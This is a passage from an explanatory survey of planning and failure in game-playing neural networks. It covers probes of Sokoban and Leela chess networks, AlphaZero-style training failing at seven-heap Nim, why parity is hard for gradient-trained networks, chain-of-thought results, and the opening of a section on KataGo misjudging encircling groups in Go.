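The researchers only had to mark one direction and close off the alternative, and the network filled in the rest of the route and followed it. A collection of separate reactions to the current position wouldn't obviously produce this behavior.

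The network's plans improve with extra time. When it had to wait five steps before moving, the routes that the probes read out better predicted what it later did. It also began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training that readable plans appeared.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reports that when the network was retrained, the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the network had learned to solve the medium levels without waiting.

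In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how the network builds its plans. It stores them in parts of its memory that the researchers call path channels, and extends them with small grids of learned weights called plan extension kernels. Each kernel covers 3 by 3 squares, so it reaches only a square's immediate neighbours, which helps to explain why long routes take time. The network performs nine layers of calculation per move, and a five-step wait adds 45 more. Leela's network, by contrast, always stops after 15 layers, so only the external search can give it more time.

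The learned planner has limits even in Sokoban. Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of testing. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 percent but took 10 hours.

### Planning or a collection of heuristics

These results refute the simplest version of the pattern-matching view, in which a network reacts only to how the current position looks. Leela's network uses information about specific future moves, and interfering with that information changes the move it chooses. The Sokoban network forms whole routes and follows new ones when researchers insert them into the network.

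The evidence doesn't rule out a more careful version of the view, at least for chess. Training may have given Leela's network thousands of narrow rules, such as "give up the knight if a pawn must take it and a rook can then reach the king". To apply a rule like that, the network would also store information about h4, so patching h4 would break the rule. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Cruz found strong differences between types of puzzle, which is consistent with this explanation, and accepts that the experiments can't show whether the network is doing "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

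These readings differ less than they seem to, because a rule that depends on where the rook can go two moves later already uses look-ahead. It is still unclear how general the method is. Leela's network reuses L12H12 later in a line and rook-like connections for a rook that hasn't arrived, which suggests that it combines reusable parts. It may well have many such parts that each work in some positions and fail in others. The evidence for a general method is stronger in Sokoban, where the same process extends routes in levels with different walls and more boxes.

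Researchers have not shown that either network performs anything close to a complete search. For Leela, this is partly because they chose puzzles with one obvious reply at each step, which a network can solve by following a single line. In the knight sacrifice, Black has only one legal reply, so that line contains all the moves a proof would need, but the experiments didn't test whether the network had established that there was no other reply. A better test would use positions where the obvious reply loses and an unlikely one saves the game.

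The forgotten puzzles show another difference from deduction. A player who has proved that a move forces checkmate has no reason to reject it for being a sacrifice. In Leela's network, the mating line only raises the move's probability, and a preference for safe play can still outweigh it.

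## Nim, a simple rule that self-play did not learn

A simple rule based on binary addition determines who is winning a game of Nim and which moves win, so researchers can check every choice a program makes exactly. Chess and Go have no comparable rule. Zhou and Riis used Nim to test how much of a game AlphaZero-style training learns. They had expected the method to become impractical on boards with more than 50 heaps, but it failed with only seven.

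### The nim-sum

In Nim, if both sides play perfectly, the player to move loses exactly when the nim-sum of the heap sizes is zero. The nim-sum is the result of writing each heap's size in binary and adding the columns without carrying. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and a column with an even number gives 0.

Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, which Zhou and Riis write as [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]:

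| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1011, or 11 in ordinary notation, so the player to move can win. A winning move must make every column even, which means changing the 8s, 2s and 1s digits of one heap. In the heap of 9, this turns 1001 into 0010, or 2, so the player takes seven counters. This is the only winning move, because the same change would add counters to any other heap. The heap of 3, for example, would have to grow to 8.

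The proof that this always works has two steps:

- If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes one heap and leaves the others alone. At least one column then goes from even to odd, so the new nim-sum isn't zero.
- If the nim-sum isn't zero, take its leftmost 1 and find a heap with a 1 in that column. Change every digit of that heap where the nim-sum has a 1. The leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The nim-sum is now zero.

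A player who can move to a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so on every later turn, and the opponent never can. The game has to end, and the empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps moving to zero takes the last counter and wins. The argument covers any number of heaps of any size. The copying strategy for two heaps is a special case, because two equal heaps have a nim-sum of zero.

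Boards that look different can have the same result. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page for playing against a near-perfect opponent, gives this as one reason why a network that matches board patterns to moves can struggle. For the player to move, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 5] are both losing positions, but [1, 4, 4], which has only one counter fewer than [1, 4, 5], is a winning position.

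Nim is also central to the theory of impartial games because, by the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size. That size can be very hard to calculate in other games, so a result about Nim doesn't automatically apply to all of them. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) test another impartial game, Chomp, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*.

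### How Zhou and Riis trained their program

Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero and trained it separately on three boards:

| Starting heaps | Legal first moves | Possible positions | Search passes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 25 | 3,840 | 50 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 36 | 46,080 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 49 | 645,120 | 100 |

The program represents the board as a string with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter removed, and a −1 between heaps. The five-heap board takes 29 symbols and the seven-heap board takes 55. The neural network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each one. It has one layer of 128 units, which feeds both the move probabilities and the value estimate.

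Training followed AlphaZero's method. For the first three moves of each training game, the program chose moves at random, with probability proportional to how often the tree search had visited them, so that training would cover a range of positions.

After each round of training, the program played against all its earlier versions to get an Elo rating. The rating rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six. On seven heaps it stopped rising after about 420 rounds. These ratings measure only whether the program was beating its own past versions, so Zhou and Riis also checked the networks' outputs against the nim-sum. They counted the policy network as correct if its top move was a winning one, and the value network as correct if it gave a positive number to a won position or a negative number to a lost one.

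| Board | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Five heaps | much better than choosing at random | about 90% correct |
| Six heaps | smaller advantage over random | just over 60% |
| Seven heaps | no better than random | about 50% |

### What the search did with more time

On five heaps, the trained program opens correctly by taking the entire heap of 9, the winning move. The policy network gives this move a probability of 97.9 percent, and the value network gives it a 99.5 percent chance of winning.

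The result is very different if the fourth heap has two fewer counters, which gives [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]. The policy network assigns a probability of 97.4 percent to taking eight counters from the last heap, one more than the winning move takes. This move loses because it leaves a nim-sum of 3. Zhou and Riis then ran the search for more than 4 million passes on this position, a difficult six-heap position, and the start of the seven-heap game. The table gives the share of visits that went to winning moves.

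| Search passes | [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] | Six-heap position | Seven-heap start (two winning moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% | 3.12% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 2.73% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% | 2.50% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% | 1.80% |

For [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], the first three percentages each amount to a single visit, and the last amounts to about nine. Zhou and Riis blame the policy network for misleading the search. This can't be the full explanation, because the search tried the winning move within its first 64 passes and would soon have returned to it if that visit had scored better than the alternatives. The value network had correctly given the favourite move only a 0.14 percent chance of winning, so that estimate is unlikely to have kept the search on that move either. The value network must have rated the position after the winning move too low, or the position after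 some other losing move too high.

Search did help on six heaps. The four moves to which the policy network gave the highest probabilities, totalling 78 percent, were all losing moves. The value network correctly rated three of them as losing but gave the other an 81 percent chance of winning. The search eventually identified the only winning move and gave it nearly all the visits.

On seven heaps, the network gave the search almost no guidance. Its highest prior was 4.4 percent, and its value estimates for the positions after the moves with the highest priors were all within 0.02 of zero. The search visited the two winning moves in the table less than half as often as it would have if it had divided its visits equally among all 49 moves.

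Zhou and Riis list three winning moves for this position, but one of them, taking 7 from the heap of 9, leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses. The position's nim-sum is 15, so the winning moves are to take 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. The table above leaves out the incorrect move. The mistake has little effect on their conclusion, because the search also neglected the other two moves they list.

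### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish champions, which win from the starting position, from experts, which play correctly in every legal position. This distinction helps explain how the program can open perfectly and then fail in such a similar position. They illustrate it with a board of one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, or [2, 1, 1, …, 1]. The winning opening takes both counters from the first heap if the number of single-counter heaps is even, and one of them if it is odd. Every remaining heap then has one counter, so neither player has any real choice for the rest of the game, and a program only has to memorise one opening move to become a champion.

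An expert also has to handle positions where some single counters are gone but the heap of two remains. The correct move then depends on parity, that is, whether the number of single counters left is odd or even. A champion playing from the start never reaches these positions, because its first move breaks up the heap of two. With n = 15, the program became a champion after 200 rounds of training but was still not an expert after thousands.

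Something similar probably happened with [1, 3, 5, 5, 9]. If the first player makes the correct opening move, the last heap is empty for the rest of the game, so this position can't occur. As the program got better at opening, the position would have come up less often in self-play, leaving fewer chances to correct the program's mistake. Random choices in early moves would have produced it occasionally, but evidently not often enough to correct the mistake.

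The five-heap program may not be a champion either. Its rating comes from games against its earlier versions, which might not have exploited its mistakes, so a perfect opponent would be a better test.

### What 90 percent accuracy means

The value network's 90 percent accuracy on five heaps sounds good, but a program that answered "winning" for every position would score the same. This follows from the number of positions with a nim-sum of zero. The fourth heap can have any size from 0 to 7. If the last heap also has seven counters or fewer, exactly one size of the fourth heap makes the nim-sum zero, whatever the other heaps contain. If the last heap has eight or nine counters, no other heap can cancel its 8s digit, so the nim-sum is never zero. The number of lost positions is therefore

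2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384

where the factors are the number of possible sizes for the first, second and third heaps, and the eight allowed sizes of the last. That is exactly 10 percent of the 3,840 positions. The same kind of count gives 3,456 lost positions on six heaps and 41,472 on seven, so always answering "winning" would score 92.5 percent and 93.6 percent.

Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap network on all 3,840 positions. At 90 percent accuracy, it got about 384 of them wrong, and these could include every lost position or none.

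The network probably did more than predict a win for every position. In each self-play game, training labels all the winner's positions +1 and all the loser's −1. The players alternate, so about half the labels are wins, even though 90 percent of possible positions are won. A network that always predicted a win would do badly on this data. The five-heap network also correctly predicted that taking the heap of 9 at the start leaves the opponent in a lost position. Still, the 90 percent figure doesn't show how often it could identify lost positions. Zhou and Riis published their trained networks, so other researchers could measure accuracy on won and lost positions separately.

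For the larger boards, Zhou and Riis used 10,000 positions that they describe only as randomly sampled, and they don't mention choosing equal numbers of won and lost positions. The six-heap network's accuracy of just over 60 percent was slightly better than chance if the sample was balanced, but far below the 92.5 percent available from a constant guess if it wasn't. The evidence that the seven-heap network had learned almost nothing useful is sound in either case, because value estimates close to zero can be positive or negative more or less arbitrarily, which would produce about 50 percent accuracy with any mixture of positions.

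### Is the rule or the training to blame?

Zhou and Riis argue that Nim is hard to learn because a player who sees only part of the board can infer so little about who is winning. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually guess reasonably well who is ahead, but in Nim, one hidden heap can make the visible heaps useless for predicting the result. The nim-sum is also built from parities, one for each column of binary digits, and neural networks often have trouble learning parity. Several other features of the experiment may also have contributed.

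Zhou and Riis also tested networks without self-play. An LSTM with 128 units learned to compute the parity of 20-bit strings perfectly at each of three learning rates, which control how much each update changes the network. At 80 bits, training took far more steps, and at some learning rates the network never did better than guessing. When training succeeded, accuracy rose abruptly from chance to perfect. With seven heaps, each column of the nim-sum has only seven digits, so Zhou and Riis don't think parity itself explains the failure on that board.

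Another experiment tested whether a network could learn winning moves when it was given the correct answers. The positions had seven, eight or nine heaps with at most two counters each. The network had to choose among three types of move:

- taking both counters from a heap of two
- taking one counter from a heap of two
- taking the counter from a heap of one

No network got more than 80 percent right, and on nine heaps the networks did no better than guessing. There are only 19,683 such nine-heap positions, and the network trained on 12.8 million examples, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failure. However, these runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with a million in the parity experiment. Success there came in a sudden jump, so some of the shorter runs could have stopped too early.

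#### The size of the experiment

Self-play on seven heaps may also have produced too little data. Zhou and Riis collected games in batches of 100, and a game between random players lasts about 10, 13 or 16 moves on the three boards. If each round of training used one batch and each board had 500 rounds, the totals would be roughly as follows:

| Board | Positions met in training, counting repeats | Average number of times per possible position |
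|---|---|---|
| Five heaps | 500,000 | 130 |
| Six heaps | 650,000 | 14 |
| Seven heaps | 800,000 | 1.2 |

Every game starts from the same position and many end in similar ones, so a large share of the seven-heap positions probably never appeared. Zhou and Riis find the failure remarkable because the board is small enough for a program to encounter most positions several times if it explores fully. On these estimates, their program explored far less than that.

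A player who knew the nim-sum rule wouldn't need to see every position, so if the network had discovered the rule, limited data wouldn't explain its mistakes. A longer training run might still have done better.

The search budget was small too. Fifty passes on a board with 25 opening moves average two per move, and 100 passes on seven heaps average about the same. AlphaZero used 800 passes in training, or about 20 to 27 for each of the 30 to 40 legal moves in a typical chess position. Zhou and Riis took their selection formula from MuZero but report an exploration constant of 0.25, a fifth of MuZero's 1.25. They warn that too low a constant makes the search less likely to try unfamiliar moves. They also tried constants from 1 to 3 in AlphaZero's simpler formula, and all worked poorly.

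Zhou and Riis found that adding layers to the network made training less stable and the results worse. They acknowledge that the program was sensitive to its settings and that they couldn't try every combination, so their choices may not have been the best. They also limit their statement about seven heaps to the resources they had. The experiment supports a claim about this kind of program at this scale, but it doesn't rule out that another AlphaZero-style system could learn seven-heap Nim.

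### Blind spots in Leela's chess

Zhou and Riis also looked for similar weaknesses in chess. They studied Leela Chess Zero, whose network was larger than the original AlphaZero's, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero. As a check, they compared the two programs on a position for which AlphaZero's evaluations are public. After about 4 million passes, AlphaZero gave White a 73.5 percent chance of winning and Leela gave 73.1 percent.

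In one position, White can sacrifice the queen on g8 and then checkmate with a knight on f7. Zhou and Riis say that any decent chess player sees this almost without calculation. Leela's policy network gives the immediate knight move a prior of 61 percent and the queen sacrifice 16 percent. Its search switches to the sacrifice after 11 passes and finds the forced mate at pass 15, in less than a millisecond.

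Zhou and Riis chose another position for its resemblance to Nim. On one side of the board, whoever moves first loses, so each player tries to leave the opponent without spare pawn moves on the other side. They compare the spare moves to heaps of three and two counters from which a player can take only one or two at a time. The comparison is loose, because that heap game has two winning first moves, while the chess position has only one, pushing a pawn to c4. Leela's policy network gives that move a probability of 21 percent and a losing pawn move 50 percent. But the value network gives White a 90 percent chance of winning after the correct move, so the search finds it within a few passes.

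The most serious failure came from a real game against the chess engine Stockfish, in which Leela moved a bishop to f5 and allowed White to force checkmate in five moves. When Zhou and Riis gave Leela the resulting position, its search didn't find the mate after more than a million passes. The first move of the mating line had the second-highest prior, at 16.5 percent, so the search would have tried it early. It must have gone wrong later in the line, where White gives up a piece on the second move. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure partly to Monte Carlo tree search, since a conventional engine with alpha-beta search usually finds such a mate almost instantly.

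This example is closer to the shallow traps that Ramanujan and colleagues found in chess, where a guided search overlooks a short forced win. It has little to do with parity or impartial games. The Nim-like position does involve parity, but Leela handles it easily with a little search. Together, the examples show that Leela's network makes mistakes in individual positions and that search usually corrects them. Three selected positions can't show how common the exceptions are.

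### The claims and the publicity

The paper's strongest claim is that AlphaZero-style programs seem unable to learn to play better than a random player on larger Nim boards. This fairly describes the seven-heap policy network when Zhou and Riis tested its top moves against the nim-sum. But it understates what the complete program learned, since its rating rose for about 420 rounds as new versions beat old ones. Zhou and Riis write that the program became more competitive without becoming an expert.

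The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026, and the university announced it under the headline *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*. The headline is broader than the study, which trained programs on Nim and examined a few chess positions from one other system. Ars Technica's headline was narrower, referring to "some games". The text of the university's announcement also qualifies its headline, explaining that the results don't diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go.

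Queen Mary University of London also wrote that the blind spots appeared "despite heavy training". The seven-heap run took about 200 hours on eight ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and much of that time went into the Elo calculations. That is substantial for a university experiment but tiny compared with AlphaZero's training, which used thousands of specialised chips. The university concluded that AI systems can do well in common cases and fail in rare but important ones. That fits the five-heap program and Leela's missed mate, but the network's failures on seven heaps weren't rare.

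The university also suggests that impartial games often need "analytic representations, not pattern learning". The experiments make this plausible for Nim, but they don't show that pattern learning fails in most impartial games. Zhou and Riis propose extending self-play instead of abandoning it. People learning Nim work through small examples on paper and look for a rule, so a program might do better if it could also write to an external memory or convert the position into another form before choosing a move.

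## Why parity is hard for neural networks, and ways round it

On seven heaps of Nim, the network that Zhou and Riis trained found winning moves no more often than chance. Several different problems could cause a failure like this:

- No setting of the network's parameters computes the rule.
- A suitable setting exists, but training doesn't find it.
- Training would find it from good examples, but self-play doesn't supply them.

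The distinction matters because the problems need different remedies. For instance, a new network design may not fix bad examples. Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity, so researchers have studied these problems using parity alone.

### Why partial knowledge earns nothing

Suppose a network has to determine whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s, and the first three are 1, 0 and 1. The total is even if the last bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. The last bit decides the answer whatever the first three are, so a network that handles three bits perfectly but ignores the fourth is right on 8 of the 16 possible strings, which is no better than guessing.

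For most rules, a network can do better than chance using only some of the relevant bits. If the task is to determine whether most of three bits are 1s, repeating the first bit gives the right answer 75 percent of the time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, relies on partial successes like this. At each step it estimates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the average error. These estimates form the gradient, which gradient descent uses to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. With parity, a network does no better than chance until it takes every relevant bit into account.

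In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits in a string. The networks had one hidden layer with ten units per bit, which is enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning became harder as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

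They also proved that the gradient hardly depends on which subset is correct. Its variance across the possible subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. At 30 bits, this limit is about a billionth of G². The bound holds for every network design, so adding layers doesn't remove the problem.

In Nim, however, the nim-sum uses every heap, so the program doesn't have to discover a hidden subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable LSTM can solve parity when the relevant bits are fixed in advance. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that fixed parities are still hard for networks with one hidden layer to learn. Such a network can represent a parity exactly with one more unit than there are bits, but training it by gradient descent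 with some added noise takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

This result explains little about boards as small as those in the Nim experiments. For a run of a million steps, the proof does not show that parities of fewer than about 250 bits are hard to learn, and each column of the seven-heap nim-sum has only seven bits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) also proves that a form of gradient descent can learn parities efficiently if researchers carefully set up the network, including its starting parameters, before training.

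### Easier examples and wrong labels

Changing the training examples can make parity much easier. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studied parities of a small, odd number of bits within a longer string. In half of the examples, the relevant bits were all the same. With three relevant bits, three 1s make the count of 1s odd and three 0s make it even, so any one of these bits determines the answer. The paper proved that gradient descent could then train a network with a single hidden layer to learn the parity.

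Showing a network easier examples first can also help. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) mixed a few strings containing mostly 0s into a set of random strings. When a string has few 1s, a 1 among the bits that determine the parity is often the only 1 among them, so it usually means that the answer is odd. If the mostly-0 strings were rare enough, a network that trained on them first needed a number of steps roughly proportional to the string's length, while a similar network that saw all the strings in random order needed at least about the square of the length.

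Similar effects occur with LSTMs. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) describes an OpenAI exercise in which an LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-bit strings, but succeeded with the same number of strings when their lengths varied from 1 to 50 bits.

Self-play provides some easy examples, because Nim boards empty as the game goes on. But it also produces wrong labels, because the winner of a game may have been in lost positions earlier. On the five-heap board, about half the labels are wins, although 90 percent of possible positions are won. If early, nearly random games contain won and lost positions in the same proportions as the full set of possible positions, at least 40 percent of their labels must be wrong.

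Zhou and Riis simulated this problem by training an LSTM on parity with some wrong labels. The share of wrong labels fell as the network improved, as it would if a program's games became more accurate. For example, if 40 percent of the labels were wrong at the start, 20 percent were wrong once the network reached 75 percent accuracy.

The LSTM still learned parity on 20-bit strings when 45 percent of the labels were wrong at first, but on 100-bit strings, more than about 5 percent prevented it. The seven-heap board takes 55 symbols, so wrong labels may have contributed to the failure there. The simulation can't show how much, because a program that plays against itself may repeatedly mislabel the same kinds of position, and the nim-sum is harder to compute than a single parity.

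### What shallow circuits can't compute

Riis also asked whether some networks cannot represent the nim-sum at all. The answer uses circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them as the input grows.

An AC⁰ circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube. A two-layer circuit can compute the parity of four bits by listing the eight strings with an odd number of 1s. This list doubles with every extra bit and has 524,288 entries for 20 bits. More layers can make the circuit smaller, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰, because with any fixed number of layers the number of gates needed grows faster than any polynomial.

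The larger class TC⁰ adds gates that can count. Let Tₖ be 1 if at least k of the four bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. Then

parity = T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄

With three 1s, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and with two, it gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. Each additional bit needs only one more counting gate, so TC⁰ circuits can compute parity easily.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024; revised 2026) proves that a restricted kind of shallow network lies in AC⁰. Its units output only 0 or 1, and their weights and thresholds come from a fixed range that doesn't grow with the board. Suppose a unit's threshold is three times its smallest nonzero weight. Any three active inputs with nonzero weights then switch it on, so the unit is equivalent to an OR over the groups of up to three inputs that are enough to do so. It can't distinguish 50 such active inputs from 51.

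Riis connects this to Nim using the same boards that separate champions from experts, which have one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. The winning move depends on whether the number of single-counter heaps is odd or even, so finding it on every such board requires computing parity. Restricted networks of polynomial size therefore can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. Riis has checked the core results with Lean, taking the classic theorem about parity as given.

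This theorem doesn't apply to ordinary networks because they can use larger thresholds, scale their weights with the input size, or carry out more steps. It also concerns boards that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a network that plays seven-heap Nim perfectly.

A recurrent network such as an LSTM can track parity with a single bit of memory that starts at 0 and flips at each 1, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the LSTM failed at Nim. The 2024 version of Riis's paper, *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, described the theory as a framework that "validates and explains" the Nim results, but the revision leaves the causes of failure in ordinary training to separate experiments.

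Zhou and Riis suggest that the LSTM's design may also have contributed. The network's output can depend on the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim.

### Three ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous nim-sum was zero, the new one depends only on the opponent's move. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, 101 has become 100, so the new nim-sum is 001. The player can restore a nim-sum of zero by reducing the 3 to 2, which changes the same binary digit (011 becomes 010). To find the nim-sum, the network only has to compare the changed heap before and after the opponent's move, however many heaps there are.

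This works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so a player who starts from an arbitrary position has to find the first winning move in some other way. The method also relies on a property of Nim, and showing the previous position did not lead to good play in Chomp.

Riis also describes a method that uses several simple policies, each playing a simulated game against itself. One policy always takes a single counter. Another takes two counters from the leftmost heap that has at least two, and takes single counters once no such heap remains. Further policies do the same with four, eight and so on. The program only needs to record who wins, which shows whether the game lasted an odd or even number of moves.

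With heaps of 2 and 3, the first policy takes five moves. Five is odd, so the last digit of the nim-sum is 1. The second policy takes two counters from each heap and then the remaining one, which makes three moves. Three is also odd, so the last two digits of the nim-sum have an odd sum, and the 2s digit must be 0. The nim-sum is therefore 01, and the winning move reduces the 3 to 2. Each policy is simple enough for a restricted network, and the parities come from counting the moves in the simulated games.

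The last method keeps a running nim-sum in memory. For heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the memory goes from 000 to 011, then to 110, then back to 000. A second pass through the heaps finds one the player can reduce to make the nim-sum zero. For 20 heaps, this takes 42 small updates per move.

### Training on 20 heaps

Riis tested the previous-position method with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Such a board has 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible positions, so no network could be trained on most of them. In each of a million examples, a perfect player moved to a nim-sum of zero and a random player replied. The network then had to find a winning move, and Riis trained it on the full set of correct answers. It had two hidden layers of 256 units and received the heap sizes in binary.

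A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8 percent of the time throughout training. If the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums were equally common, guessing one would be right 6.7 percent of the time, so this network had learned very little. The network that also saw the previous position did far better:

| Passes through the training data | Winning moves on new positions |
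|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

Accuracy stayed near 54 percent for some time before rising. In 46,204 of its 46,206 mistakes during that plateau, the network changed a heap correctly except in the last binary digit. It is unclear why the network learned that digit last. The results come from one training run of each network, so they don't show how reliably training would succeed.

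In another experiment, Riis trained a network to imitate the four policies needed for four-digit heaps, then used it in simulated games to sort 2,000 single positions into won and lost. It got all of them right, using an average of 2.87 simulated games per position. With only the policy that takes one counter at a time, it scored 76.8 percent, because this policy can't detect an even nim-sum.

The program could get a perfect score even if the network couldn't recover the whole nim-sum, because it needed only one policy to indicate that the nim-sum wasn't zero. Two of the network's policies gave the correct outcome in only about 74 percent of games. Choosing a winning move would require every digit of the nim-sum.

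In both experiments, people who knew the winning strategy supplied the correct moves or policies. Riis didn't test whether self-play could discover them, and didn't train a network on the running-sum method.

### Friedman's challenge

In *AI Challenge* (2017), the mathematical logician Harvey Friedman had already asked whether a computer could discover the strategy unaided. He allowed the program to know about game trees but not the winning strategy. Supplying an enormous collection of perfectly played games would also weaken the test, because a mathematician discovering the strategy wouldn't have one. AI had found its own ways to play chess and Go, and Friedman wanted to know what kind of task would force it to work as people do.

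John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied with an early version of the running-sum method. He used correct answers to train networks to compute the nim-sum of up to ten five-digit binary numbers, and this worked without difficulty. He saw no fundamental reason why self-play should fail, but expected it to need a huge number of games. He thought it would be harder to make a network that searches for the mathematical rule and verifies it.

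In *NIM/Deep Learning*, Shipman (2017) objected that giving the network heap sizes in binary is cheating because it supplies part of the solution. In an earlier message, quoted in Mossakowski's *AI Challenge* (2017), Shipman had asked for dozens or hundreds of heaps, with sizes in a notation other than binary. With so many heaps, a program couldn't succeed just by storing the value of every position.

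No system in this literature has met the challenge. Friedman asked again in March 2022 how well the new programs played Nim, and Chow (2022), in *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM*, could only point back to the 2017 discussion. Zhou and Riis's self-play program was given no strategy or binary numbers, but it failed at seven heaps. Riis's 20-heap networks were given both binary numbers and correct answers. A current language model can state the nim-sum rule, but the rule was almost certainly in its training text.

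### Writing out the steps

A language model can compute sequentially by writing intermediate steps before its answer, a method called chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text acts as a memory.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how writing intermediate steps changes what a transformer can represent. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, which includes parity, so this limit doesn't rule parity out. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a slightly modified transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. A machine for parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can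 solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues later obtained a related result for transformers with limited numerical precision, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

For parity, the more important benefit of written steps is in training, because they turn one long parity into a series of short ones. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and each depends only on the previous one and the next bit. A network can therefore get credit for one correct step before it has learned the rest.

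Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. Without those results, learning takes many steps. Their theorem concerns the parity of a subset of the bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable result for the parity of all the bits.

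Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use written steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the model still preferred short answers, which were right half the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then quickly raised its accuracy to 100 percent, and its answers grew from one symbol to 50. A shallow transformer can represent parity without written steps, so the initial difficulty was in learning it.

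A short calculation shows why the answers got longer. Suppose the model writes out the steps a quarter of the time, and these long answers are always right, while its short answers are right half the time. If training keeps only correct answers, long ones make up 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40 percent, of those kept. If the model then writes long answers 40 percent of the time, their share rises to 57 percent in the next round and 73 percent in the one after.

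Writing out intermediate steps therefore makes parity much easier to learn, if training shows the model which steps to write. Kim and Suzuki supplied the intermediate results, and Tsilivis and colleagues included worked examples in the training data. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning can learn all the steps at once, but with a reward that checks each step against the correct one. Self-play in Nim provides only the result of the game, so a program that could write notes would still have to discover that binary digits and running parities were worth writing down. None of these studies tested whether a program could do this.

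## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge encircling groups

In 2022, researchers found a type of position that the Go program KataGo misjudges so badly that a good amateur can learn to beat it. Judging these positions correctly requires counting the empty points around a group of stones, which Go players can do exactly. The positions therefore test whether the program has a method that works for every group or only for the usual shapes.

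### Groups, liberties and rings

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty regions, called eyes, is permanently safe. As Cohen explains, the opponent can't fill both eyes because they place only one stone at a time.

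Sometimes two opposing groups shut each other in and neither can make two eyes, so the players race to fill each other's liberties. Suppose Black's group has five liberties, White's has seven, and they share none. White wins the race even if Black moves first, because White needs five moves to capture and Black needs seven. Shared liberties and large eyes complicate the count, but the principle is the same.

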